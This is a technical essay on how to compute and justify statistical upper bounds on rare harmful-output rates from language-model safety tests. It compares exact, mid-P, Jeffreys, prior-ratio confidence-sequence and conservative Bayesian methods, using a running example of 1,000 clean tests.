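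Garthwaite and colleagues prove that no other method without added randomness has coverage closer to the nominal level than the mid-P method at any true rate θ, provided the other method's bounds never fall as the count rises and reach 100% when every output is harmful. At a given θ, coverage under such a method must equal the probability of at least i harmful outputs for some whole number i, and the mid-P method always uses the i that brings this probability closest to 95%. The mid-P method also meets their local condition at the usual levels for samples of up to 200.

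This makes mid-P the best choice for anyone who considers coverage two points too high no better than coverage two points too low. Its coverage still falls short at some rates. When a model's harm rate is 0.24%, the "95%" bound is below the true rate in about 9% of samples.

Brown and colleagues argue that the Jeffreys interval is approximately a mid-P interval, which would give a Bayesian method a frequentist justification. Thulin found an error in a key step of their argument, although the two methods do give similar results for moderate counts. They differ most when the sample contains no harmful outputs. The Jeffreys bound is then 0.192%, and its worst coverage is five percentage points lower than that of the mid-P bound.

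Cousins and colleagues defend mid-P by averaging coverage over repeated data at a fixed true value, which they can do because the total number of events in their physics problem varies at random between experiments. They find that mid-P does very well on this average, which avoids the objection to averaging over rates that the model does not have. But it would help the developer little. If the number of tests varied around 1,000 in the same way, by about 32 in either direction, the mid-P bound after a clean sample would vary by only about 3%, and coverage at a true rate of 0.25% would still be about 92%.

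### What exactness costs

Thulin compared the Jeffreys interval with the exact interval, which guarantees coverage. The two-sided exact interval is longer by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true proportion or the confidence level, and needs about 40 more observations to reach an expected length of 0.05. The one-sided exact bound is higher than the Jeffreys bound by about 1/(2n) on average, or 0.05 percentage points with 1,000 tests.

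These formulas assume that the sample contains a fair number of both outcomes. After a clean sample, the exact bound exceeds the Jeffreys bound by 0.107 points, about twice what the one-sided formula predicts. The next table compares the bounds in the running example.

| 95% upper bound | After 1,000 clean tests | Lowest coverage at harm rates up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, level raised to 98.6% | 0.302% | at least 95% |
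| Exact | 0.299% | 95% |
| Exact, adjusted with equal weights | 0.289% | 94.5% |
| Mid-P | 0.230% | 90% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.192% | 85% |
| Developer's prior | 0.027% | nearly 0% |

With the exact bound, a developer needs about 1,300 clean tests instead of 1,000 to report 0.230%, and about 1,560 to report 0.192%.

Statisticians disagree about whether guaranteed coverage justifies a more conservative bound. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and reject it unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. In published comments on their paper, George Casella objects that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta reject the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little. They compare the choice of interval to the choice of a fortune teller, and say anyone would prefer one who is right more often than promised.

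Corcoran and Mehta also calculated that some exact two-sided intervals are hardly longer than the approximate ones. Brown and colleagues replied that the same plots show them to be up to 8% or 10% longer, which they do not consider negligible. They also argued that modern statistics usually treats a stated level as approximate, because most models are approximations anyway. They conceded that the binomial model is sometimes known to hold very precisely, as it does for randomly drawn prompts. When prompts share templates, the binomial model's error can easily exceed the difference between mid-P and the exact bound. That is a reason to correct for the shared templates, but it does not justify adding the error from mid-P.

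Another argument against exact methods, which Thulin takes from Newcombe and Nurminen, is that approximate methods tend to have their lowest coverage at rates near 0 or 1, where it may not matter. That is reasonable for an opinion poll, but for rare harms the same fact supports exact methods, because the rates of interest are near zero.

Agresti and Min note that legal settings, too, can require guaranteed coverage. Researchers are still extending such guarantees. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends an interval with guaranteed coverage at every sample size for the average of scores that take a limited set of values, such as severity ratings. For yes-or-no results, it is the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval.

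For a published safety bound, guaranteed coverage seems worth about 300 extra tests if the tests are automated. If each test takes hours of expert work, a developer may not be able to afford the extra ones, and can instead use the exact method at a 90% level from the start. When the sample contains no harmful outputs, this gives the same 0.230% bound as mid-P, and its coverage is at least 90% at every harm rate.

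## Using any prior without losing coverage

Comparing each rate's posterior density with its prior density is a better way to combine the developer's prior with guaranteed coverage than reporting a higher quantile of the posterior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, keep every rate whose prior density divided by its posterior density is below 1/α, which is 20 at the 95% level. The upper bound is the highest rate they keep. In the running example, the developer's prior gives a bound of 0.309%, slightly above the exact bound of 0.299%. Its coverage is at least 95% at every harm rate, however wrong the prior is.

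### How the ratio works

Bayes' theorem says that the posterior density is the prior density times P(x | θ)/m(x). Here P(x | θ) is the probability of the observed results at rate θ, and m(x) is their overall probability when θ comes from the prior. The prior density cancels, so the ratio is

R(θ) = π(θ) / π(θ | x) = m(x) / P(x | θ)

The method therefore drops a rate when the results are at least 20 times as probable under the whole prior as at that rate. Under the developer's prior, 1,000 clean tests have a probability of 90.9%, compared with 4.48% if the rate were 0.31%. The ratio is 20.3, so the method drops 0.31%. At 0.30% the ratio is 18.3, so it keeps 0.30%.

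Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, trace the method, which is older than its current name, to a 1970 paper by Herbert Robbins. The method is closely related to the support interval, which Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals*, define as the set of values that make the data at least k times as likely as a specified alternative does. If the alternative is the developer's prior and k is 1/20, the two methods give the same set.

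### Why coverage holds for any prior

The proof follows the ratio at the true rate θ, one test at a time. Before any tests, the prior and posterior are identical, so the ratio is 1. Let q be the posterior mean after the tests so far, which is also the probability that the developer's calculation gives to a harmful output on the next test. The next result multiplies the ratio by

- q/θ if the output is harmful, which has probability θ
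- (1 − q)/(1 − θ) if it is harmless, which has probability 1 − θ

The average of the two factors is θ · q/θ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q)/(1 − θ) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

So the expected value of the ratio after the next test always equals its current value, whatever q is. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. For example, the developer's prior starts with q at 0.01%. If the true rate is 0.3%, a harmful output divides the ratio by 30 and a harmless one raises it by about 0.29%. Weighted by their probabilities, the fall and the rise cancel exactly.

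The second step is Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that a nonnegative martingale starting at 1 ever reaches a high value. Suppose we freeze the ratio the first time it reaches 1/α. Its expected value is still 1 after any number of tests. Let P be the probability that it has reached 1/α by then. Because the ratio is never negative, the samples in which it reached 1/α contribute at least P/α to the expected value, so P/α ≤ 1 and P ≤ α. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and cannot borrow has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20.

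The method drops the true rate only if the ratio at that rate reaches 1/α, so this happens in at most 5% of samples.

The proof does not require the true rate to come from the prior. It averages over test results at one fixed θ, and uses the prior only to supply the predictions q. Bad predictions make the ratio grow more slowly at false rates, so more false rates stay in the set. *The E-Posterior* (Grünwald, 2023) describes the same behavior in a broader family of methods, where a bad choice of the input that replaces the prior makes the bounds "get loose rather than wrong".

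### What the prior must satisfy

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require a prior that gives some weight to every possible rate, because otherwise the ratio of densities would be zero divided by zero at some rates. Writing the ratio as m(x)/P(x | θ) avoids this problem. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) prove coverage for that form with any prior that doesn't depend on the data, in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*.

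If a prior is spread evenly between 0 and 0.05%, its credible bound can never exceed 0.05%. The ratio bound from the same prior is 0.32% after 1,000 tests with no harmful outputs, and it rises if any appear.

The developer has to fix the prior before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer could choose the prior that makes the observed results most probable, which would replace m(x) in the ratio with the highest likelihood. As Kirschner and colleagues point out, the resulting ratio is not a martingale, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

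### The bound in the running example

After a clean sample, P(x | θ) is (1 − θ)^n. The method keeps θ if m/(1 − θ)^n is below 1/α, where m is the probability that the prior gave to a clean sample. Solving for θ gives the upper bound

1 − (α · m)^(1/n)

This is the formula for the exact bound with α multiplied by m. Since m cannot exceed 1, the result is never below the floor of 0.299%. For the developer's prior, m is 9,999/10,999, and for the uniform prior it is 1/1,001. The table also gives the bound after three harmful outputs, which has to be solved for numerically.

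| Prior | Probability of a clean sample (m) | Bound, 0 harmful in 1,000 | Bound, 3 harmful in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's, Beta(1, 9,999) | 90.9% | 0.309% | 1.69% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1.8% | 0.70% | 1.43% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 0.99% | 1.64% |
| None (exact bound) | – | 0.299% | 0.77% |

After a clean sample, the developer's confident prior gives the bound closest to the exact one, which reverses the order that caution would suggest. This happens because a clean sample was likely under the confident prior. Under the uniform prior, about half of the outputs were expected to be harmful, so a clean sample was unlikely and the resulting bound is more than three times as high.

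With the ratio method, a wrong prior loosens the bound but preserves its coverage. After three harmful outputs, the ratio bound from the developer's prior is more than twice the exact bound, while the credible bound from the same prior is only 0.07%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the developer's credible bound holds in 0.06% of samples, but the ratio bound always holds.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend the uniform prior for people who have no idea what the true value is, but add that riskier priors have a fairly small statistical downside. The table supports the second point better than the first. When the developer's prior is badly wrong, its bound is 1.69%, hardly worse than the uniform prior's 1.64%. When it is right, its bound is less than a third of the uniform prior's, so defaulting to a uniform prior for rare harms can mean a much looser bound.

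A prior can put too much weight at zero. One with all its weight there has m = 1 and reaches the floor of 0.299% exactly. But it gives any harmful output probability zero, so if even one occurs, the ratio is zero at every rate above zero, the method keeps all those rates, and the bound rises to 100%.

After three harmful outputs, the developer's ratio bound is higher than the exact bound mostly because of the prior, but partly because of the method itself. Even a prior that put all its weight on the observed rate, 0.3%, would give a bound of 0.94%, compared with 0.77% for the exact bound. No other prior could give a lower ratio bound, because none makes the observed result more probable. The method's coverage is therefore higher than it needs to be. With the developer's prior, coverage is 95.5% at rates just above 0.309%, but 99.5% at rates just above 0.75%, where the true rate first exceeds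 the bound given after one harmful output.

The ratio bound's 95% refers only to coverage. Although the bound is computed from Bayesian quantities, it is not a 95% credible bound, because under the developer's posterior the probability that the rate is below 0.309% is practically 100%.

### A separate prior for each rate

Part of the width is avoidable. With three harmful outputs and the developer's prior, the method keeps rates from 0.006% to 1.69%. It therefore also rules out very low rates, which is unnecessary for a reader who wants only an upper bound.

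*Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026) builds its confidence sets by testing each candidate value with a prior chosen for that value. This lets us test each candidate rate only against lower rates. To test 0.5%, for example, the developer would restrict the prior to rates below 0.5% and rescale it to a total weight of one. The proof still works because it uses only the ratio at the true rate, which has a single prior fixed in advance.

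This change lowers the bound after a clean sample from 0.99% to 0.45% for the uniform prior and from 0.70% to 0.38% for the Jeffreys prior. After three harmful outputs, both priors give a bound of about 1.1%. The change doesn't improve the bound for the developer's prior, because nearly all of that prior's weight was already on rates below the ones in question.

### Stopping whenever the developer likes

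The exact bound would be the better choice in every row of the table if the developer had fixed the number of tests in advance. The ratio bound is wider, but the developer can check it after every test and stop for any reason, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the ratio at the true rate ever reaches 20.

The exact bound loses its stated coverage if a developer keeps testing until the result is favorable. Suppose a developer wants to report a bound of 0.299% and the true rate is just above it. The developer runs 1,000 tests and reports the bound if none produces a harmful output, which happens 5% of the time. Otherwise the developer keeps testing and checks again at about 1,580 tests, where one harmful output in total would give the same bound, then at about 2,100 with two and 2,590 with three. By the fourth check, the chance of having reported a false bound is about 11%,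 even though each calculation is correct for its own sample size.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) states the general limitation that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee applies only at a sample size chosen in advance. Pace and Salvan show that if a study keeps collecting data without end and repeatedly computes ordinary 95% intervals for a normal mean, two of those intervals are certain not to overlap at some point, so at least one must miss the true mean.

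The posterior doesn't depend on why the developer stopped, and a credible bound's coverage averaged over the prior is still 95%. But its coverage at a particular rate can fall as the developer waits for a favorable result, just as the exact bound's can.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, Chang (2026) notes that the exact bound for a run without events assumes a fixed sample size, and recommends a confidence sequence when the stopping time depends on the data. If a developer uses a confidence sequence and stops testing as soon as the whole interval lies below some limit, the chance of wrongly declaring the rate to be below that limit is at most α.

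Being free to stop at any time requires few extra tests when the developer's prior is good. To report a bound of 0.299% with the ratio method, the developer needs 1,033 clean tests instead of 1,000. With the uniform prior, the number is about 3,750. If one harmful output appears when using the developer's prior, the developer can continue testing and reach the same bound at about 2,270 tests, and the coverage guarantee still holds. This assumes that the model doesn't change during testing, since retesting after each fix raises a separate problem.

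Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, developed a version for online experiments using Dirichlet priors, which extend the beta to more than two outcomes. They apply it, for example, to gradual software releases, in which engineers compare error counts between the old and new versions and want to stop as soon as the new one proves worse. The error guarantees of the standard tests it replaces hold only if the engineers perform the test once. Lindon and Malek prefer a prior concentrated near the hypothesis under test when they expect departures from it to be small.

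The drawback is that coverage at any single sample size is higher than it needs to be. Pace and Salvan show that it approaches 100% as the sample grows. They consider this acceptable in exchange for results that later data rarely contradict. Their argument extends to separate studies. If a developer and a regulator each test the same model on their own prompts from the same source, and each use the ratio method with their own prior, their two 95% sets will overlap with probability at least 0.95², or about 90%, even if neither accepts the other's prior.

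### Beyond independent tests

Kirschner and colleagues show that the same argument turns any Bayesian model into a confidence set, provided the model includes the true distribution of the data. The observations don't have to be independent or identically distributed. If each result depends on earlier ones, the developer can use a model that gives the probability of the next result given all the earlier ones, and the expected value of the next factor is still 1.

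The method also keeps its coverage when m(x) is underestimated, because a lower m(x) lowers the ratio and the method then keeps more rates. This helps in complicated models, where m(x) is often too hard to calculate exactly and researchers use an approximation that is guaranteed not to exceed it. If a developer's approximation were half the true m(x) in the running example, the bound after a clean sample would rise from 0.309% to 0.378%.

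A wrong model is more serious than a wrong prior, because the method allows any prior but not any model of how the tests produce their results. Kirschner and colleagues relax their main assumption for some classes of models, including those in which every mixture of two members is also a member. But the guarantee then applies to the member of the class closest to the truth, which may not have the harm rate readers care about.

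Waudby-Smith and Ramdas designed their version for sampling without replacement from a finite list. It would suit a developer who has a fixed list of prompts, with one settled verdict for each, and checks them in random order. The confidence set shrinks as fewer prompts remain and contains only the true count once the developer has checked them all. In a simulated poll of 1,000 people split 650 to 350, the method identified the majority after 123 calls.

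### Can a prior shorten a fixed-sample bound?

A developer who does fix the number of tests might still hope to use prior knowledge to get a tighter bound with full coverage. Statisticians have studied this for two-sided intervals since the 1960s. Farchione and Kabaila (2007), in *Confidence intervals for the normal mean utilizing prior information*, start from a result by John Pratt. Suppose earlier experience suggests that a normal mean μ is zero. With a sample average x̄ and a known standard deviation σ, the 95% interval with the smallest expected length when μ really is zero runs from

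min(0, x̄ − 1.645σ/√n) to max(0, x̄ + 1.645σ/√n)

The usual interval uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because it splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two ends. Pratt's interval assigns the whole 5% to the error that matters for distinguishing a candidate value from zero.

When the guess that μ is zero is right, Pratt's interval is about 15% shorter on average than the usual one, and no 95% interval can do better. But the interval still extends to zero when the guess is wrong, so its expected length grows without limit as μ moves away from zero. Farchione and Kabaila fix this by giving some weight to every value of μ as well as to zero. One version of their interval is about 10% shorter than the usual interval when the guess is right, and never more than about 10% longer on average. It also returns to the usual interval when the data strongly contradict the guess.

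*Confidence intervals with maximal average power* (Bartels, Mielke and Glimm, 2019) constructs intervals for proportions using the same ratio as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, but replaces the fixed cut-off of 20 with a separate cut-off for each rate. Each cut-off is the smallest that gives 95% coverage at the chosen sample size. Among all intervals with that coverage, these have the highest chance of excluding false rates, averaged over the prior.

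In their example with 100 trials, they compared a Beta(100, 100) prior, concentrated around 50%, with Beta(½, ½). When the true rate was 55%, the interval from the concentrated prior excluded a rate of 45% in 62% of samples, compared with 46% for Beta(½, ½). The concentrated prior raised the average chance of excluding a false rate from 15.4% to 18.5% when they drew the true rates from that prior, but lowered it from 79.8% to 66.4% when they drew them from Beta(½, ½). As with the ratio bound, a mistaken prior makes the intervals less informative but doesn't reduce their coverage below 95%.

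Bartels and colleagues leave one-sided intervals for later work, but we can apply their procedure to the running example. With the developer's prior, the upper limit is 0.299% after a clean sample and 0.77% after three harmful outputs, both the same as the exact bound. The separate cut-offs remove all the extra width of the ratio bound, but they also remove the freedom to stop early. At a rate of 0.77%, three harmful outputs are about 49 times as probable as under the developer's prior, so a cut-off of 20 easily keeps that rate. Bartels and colleagues' procedure drops rates just above 0.77% because, at those rates, three or fewer harmful outputs would occur in less than 5% of samples.

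No prior can lower these limits further, because the exact bound is already the lowest of all bounds that have full coverage and never fall as the count of harmful outputs rises. A low count is always the best evidence for ruling out a rate in favor of lower ones, whichever lower rates the developer thinks likely, so every prior leads to the same test.

The gains in two-sided intervals come from moving the risk of error from one end to the other, and a one-sided upper bound already has all of that risk at the upper end. With three harmful outputs in 1,000 tests, moving all the risk there lowers the upper limit from 0.87% to 0.77%. A developer gets the full reduction by deciding in advance to report only an upper bound.

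## Bounds from priors that are only partly trusted

After 1,000 clean tests, a developer can report a bound below 0.299% only by giving up full coverage and relying on beliefs about the model. Those beliefs don't have to form a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which engineers developed for safety-critical software, an assessor states one or two beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the harm rate is at most 0.01%. The reported bound is the highest that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. In the running example, this belief gives a 95% bound of 0.085%, about three times the 0.027% from the developer's full prior.

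### The worst prior that fits one belief

Let φ be the prior probability that θ is at most ε. Many priors are consistent with a given φ. For a claimed bound u above ε, the worst of these priors is the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that θ is at most u.

A clean sample multiplies the prior weight at each rate by (1 − θ)^n, which falls as θ rises. The worst prior therefore puts all of φ at ε itself, where a clean sample reduces it most. It puts the remaining 1 − φ just above u. Any weight between ε and u would support the claim, and a clean sample would nearly eliminate any weight far above u. The posterior probability that the claim is true is then

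φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − u)^n]

Setting this to 0.95 makes the first term in the denominator 19 times the second. Solving for u gives, for small rates,

u ≈ ε + (1/n) ln[19(1 − φ)/φ]

If φ is 95% or more, the bound is simply ε. The table shows the result for ε = 0.01% and 1,000 clean tests.

| Belief that the rate is at most 0.01% (φ) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.010% |
| 90% | 0.085% |
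| 80% | 0.166% |
| 70% | 0.219% |
| 50% | 0.304% |

The belief has to be at least 51% before it improves on the exact bound of 0.299%.

The same calculation shows how much the developer's original bound depends on the detailed shape of the prior. Beta(1, 9,999) gives a 63% probability that the rate is at most 0.01%. If the developer keeps only that statement, the bound is 0.250%. If the developer also keeps the prior's 90% probability that the rate is at most 0.023%, the bound falls to 0.088%. The full prior gives 0.027%, but only because it also specifies how quickly the probability falls at higher rates, which is the part a developer would find hardest to justify.

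### What the bound still lacks

The 0.085% bound does not have full coverage. At a true rate of 0.1%, 37% of samples are clean, and each of them gives a bound below the true rate. Coverage is lowest, at 57%, for true rates just above 0.085%.

This coverage is still far better than the 0.06% from the developer's full prior at a true rate of 0.1%, because a single harmful output now has a much larger effect. The belief allows the rate to be zero, so after a harmful output the worst prior is one that had put all of the probability φ on a rate of zero. The harmful output rules out that rate and leaves only rates above the claimed bound, so no bound below 100% is possible, no matter how many of the other outputs are harmless.

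To avoid this, the assessor must also state a belief that the rate is no lower than some small figure. If that figure is one in a million, one harmful output in 1,000 tests raises the bound from 0.085% to 0.99%, about twice the exact bound for the same result.

### From reactor software to language models

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method after a dispute over Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The reactor's protection software was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone fairly confident of the stricter limit could treat the looser one as certain.

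Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning is valid. They looked for the prior that gives the highest probability of failure on the next demand, which equals the posterior mean of the failure rate. Before any testing, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 to treat one in 1,000 as a safe figure for that probability.

Tests without failures quickly lower the worst-case mean. With 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.05%, the worst-case mean falls from 1.05% before testing to 0.057% after 50 successful demands. It can never fall below 0.05%, because the worst prior puts no weight on lower rates. An expert who also thinks the software may contain no faults can obtain a lower worst-case mean. Fault-free software is plausible for a simple protection system, but a harm rate of exactly zero is hard to defend for a language model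 that samples its words at random, because it assigns some probability to a vast range of outputs.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, moved from the mean to an upper bound and allowed for failures. They proved that the worst prior puts all its probability on two points, as in the derivation above. They then calculated how many miles a self-driving car must drive to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million, but one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

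A single death largely removes this advantage. To support a somewhat stricter claim after one death, the classical method requires 243 million miles, while the conservative method with the 90% belief requires 3.88 billion. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference serves public safety, since an ordinary prior can contain unintended optimistic assumptions.

The calculations so far assume independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces that assumption with a model in which each result can depend on the previous one. In the extreme case, every result repeats the first, so a thousand clean tests give no more evidence than one. An assessor states a full prior for the failure rate but gives only a probability that the tests are positively correlated. The worst prior consistent with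 these statements places that probability on failure rates above the claimed bound and has every result repeat the first.

One of the three priors that Salako and Zhao tested, Beta(1, 10,000), is almost the same as the developer's. With a 5% probability that tests are positively correlated, confidence in the bound rises as clean tests accumulate, then falls toward zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens whenever the probability of positive correlation is above zero, because a very long clean run is eventually stronger evidence that the tests are uninformative than that the system is safe. Adding the same 5% doubt to the 90% belief in the running example raises the bound from 0.085% to about 14%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives worst-case priors for samples that contain failures.

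Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for any number of beliefs. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability for each. The worst prior is the one that gives the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m demands without failure. It puts each interval's probability at a single point, usually one of the interval's ends. As the intervals become narrower, this lowest probability approaches the one from a complete prior.

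An assessor who only partly trusts a uniform prior on the failure rate can keep just the probabilities it assigns to three intervals, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000. To be 99% confident that the next 46 demands will succeed, an assessor with the complete uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without failure, while one who keeps only the three probabilities needs 46,861. After one failure, the figures are 9,229 and 52,320. Most of the confidence in the first calculation therefore comes from the uniform prior's flat shape within the intervals, even though that prior looks neutral.

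Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question and set of results. In the running example, with 90% belief in a rate of at most 0.01%, the worst prior for the 95% bound puts the other 10% of belief just above 0.085%. The worst prior for the posterior mean puts it at about 0.114% and gives a mean of 0.014%. A developer who calculated one quantity from the prior that is worst for the other would get an answer that is too optimistic.

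Researchers have begun to apply sets of priors to language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, report a range of posterior distributions instead of one. They weight each type of task by how often users request it and assume that every task starts in a fresh session. They study general reliability, such as success on coding tasks, so the method has not yet been tested on harm rates near 0.01%.

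### Working back from the claim to the belief

A reader who distrusts the developer's beliefs can run the calculation in the other direction. Reverse-Bayes analysis, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, starts with the claim and the test results and works out what someone would have to believe beforehand for the claim to follow. With one belief and a clean sample, the required odds are

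φ/(1 − φ) = 19 · [(1 − u)/(1 − ε)]^n

For 1,000 clean tests and ε = 0.01%, this gives:

| Claimed 95% upper bound | Belief needed that the rate is at most 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 0.027% | 94% |
| 0.05% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 0.2% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 51% |

To accept the developer's bound of 0.027% on this basis, a reader must already be 94% sure that the rate is at most 0.01%. Without the 1,000 tests, the reader would have to be 95% sure, so the tests contribute almost nothing to the claim. A regulator can judge whether 94% is reasonable without studying beta distributions or knowing how the developer chose the prior.

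A claim requires less prior belief as the number of clean tests grows. For a bound of 0.1%, the required belief falls from 89% after 1,000 clean tests to 76% after 2,000 and 56% after 3,000. The exact bound after 3,000 clean tests is also 0.1%, but it requires no prior belief because it guarantees coverage, not a 95% probability that this model's rate is below the bound.

The answer also depends on ε. If the reader's belief is about the claimed bound, so that ε equals u, the required belief is 95% however many clean tests there are. The worst prior then puts its weight just below and just above the bound, and no realistic number of tests can distinguish rates that close together. The tests help only if the reader has some confidence that the rate is well below the claimed bound.

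### Earning the belief from earlier models

Reverse-Bayes analysis identifies the prior belief required to support a claim, but the developer still has to justify that belief. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that expert judgment is enough. They note that people estimate probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A developer seldom gets such feedback about a harm rate near 0.01%.

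A record of earlier models could provide a value for φ. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with the share of similar systems, with similar evidence behind them, that turned out to be sound after long use, then reducing it to allow for weaknesses in the data. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, also use the operating experience of earlier systems.

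When φ is based on a record, outsiders can check it. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little have argued for "calibrated Bayes", in which researchers draw conclusions with Bayesian methods but also check how often those conclusions would be right in repeated use. Here the repetitions are a developer's successive models. If at least 90% of them have harm rates of 0.01% or less, then in the long run at least 95% of the 0.085% bounds reported after clean samples will be true, whatever the rates of the other models. Up to 11% of those bounds could be false if the real share is only 80%, and up to 32% if it is 50%.

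This is a form of average coverage, like the guarantee for a complete prior, but it assumes much less because the developer only has to be right about one share rather than the whole distribution of rates.

A developer needs a record of many earlier models to check the share. Suppose those models are independent draws from the same process and the developer knows each one's rate. If all of them have rates of at most 0.01%, the exact method requires 29 models to support a share of 90% at the 95% level. If one model has a higher rate, it requires 46. Ten models with no exceptions support a share of only 74%, and setting φ to 74% gives a bound of 0.199%. Five support 55%, which gives a bound of 0.284%, hardly better than the exact bound. The OpenAI record described earlier covers only four models.

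The developer also has to establish each earlier model's rate. One way is to require 29,956 clean tests per model, enough to support a bound of 0.01%. Because a model with a slightly higher rate could still pass by luck, the developer would need 31 earlier models instead of 29, or about 929,000 clean tests in total. This record would justify a bound of 0.085% for the new model after 1,000 clean tests. The developer could report the same bound, with full coverage and no prior, by running about 2,540 more clean tests on the new model.

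Using earlier data to justify the belief therefore makes sense only if those data exist anyway, as they might when a developer monitors released models, or if each new test is very expensive. Even then, the developer gets a weaker guarantee than the extra tests would provide.

Another approach uses the size and spread of the earlier rates instead of counting how many fell below a limit. Empirical Bayes methods estimate a prior from a set of related cases, and ordinary versions assume it has a particular shape. The economists Timothy Armstrong, Michal Kolesár and Mikkel Plagborg-Møller developed a robust version, which widens the intervals until their average coverage reaches the nominal level for any prior with the estimated spread.

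A similar but simpler calculation uses only the prior's mean. If a developer's models have an average harm rate of 0.01%, and nothing else is known, the worst-case 95% bound after 1,000 clean tests is 0.088%. The worst prior puts about 11% of the models just above that bound and the rest at zero. The developer's prior has the same mean but gives a bound of 0.027%, and the whole reduction comes from its specific shape.

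But a record of only a few models gives a poor estimate of the mean rate of a rare harm. If one model in a hundred had a harm rate of 1% and the others had none, the mean would be 0.01%, and a record of 20 models would contain no harmful model 82% of the time.

### Why a new model may not belong to the series

Even a long record helps only if the new model resembles the earlier ones. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that nobody can rule out that the current product is an anomaly among the past products used to judge it. A language model's developer may have changed its training data, safety training or tools. Successive models may also share data and methods. If so, 29 of them provide less information than 29 independent draws. A change that affects all later models could make the whole record irrelevant.

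An assessor can state a probability that the new model is no worse than its predecessor, instead of assuming that it belongs to the series. Zhao, Salako and colleagues worked out the worst case for this belief too. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim about human drivers. The company then updates the car. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

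Their theorem gives similar results for a language model. Suppose the old model passed 10,000 tests with no harmful output, and the developer had been 90% confident beforehand that its rate was at most 0.01%. The new model then passes 1,000 tests. If the developer is 99% sure that the new model is no worse than the old one, the 95% bound for the new model is 0.023%. If the developer is only 95% sure, the bound is 0.121%, and if 90% sure, it is 0.196%. A few percentage points of doubt about this change the bound more than most choices of method discussed so far. Being 99% sure would be hard to defend on OpenAI's record, in which a category's rate more than tripled in about 15% of comparisons between successive models.

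More data on the old model do not solve this problem. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) found that a longer failure-free record for the old version at first increases confidence in the new one, but eventually reduces it. An extremely long record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe. It is then much harder for the new version to be no worse, and the stated beliefs still allow a very safe system to have a very unsafe successor. In their example with a target of one failure in 100 million, confidence peaked when the old version had completed about 500 million runs without failure.

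Salako and colleagues also compared several mathematical formulations of the same informal belief, that the new version is an improvement. They found that similar-looking formulations supported noticeably different claims, and they warn that choosing the one with the most favorable result would be "an unethical and dangerous practice". A developer who relies on a record of earlier models faces the same temptation, because the developer decides which models count as similar and where to set ε. Excluding one model with a high harm rate as unrepresentative can make the record support φ = 90% when the full record does not.

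## How red-team samples depart from independent draws

The bounds so far assume that the 1,000 tests are independent draws from one source and that every verdict is correct. Red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs, rarely meet those conditions. For example, if the 1,000 outputs come from 100 prompts, the exact bound can rise from 0.299% to 2.95%. Most violations of these assumptions can be corrected for, but usually only with information that a sample with no harmful outputs cannot provide.

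### Several outputs from the same prompt

Evaluators often generate several outputs for each prompt, such as 10 for each of 100 prompts. Whether these count as 1,000 tests depends on which rate the developer reports. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers the questions in one test set, from generalized accuracy, which covers all the similar questions the set could have contained. The corresponding harm rates are the average over the 100 chosen prompts and the average over the population of prompts they came from.

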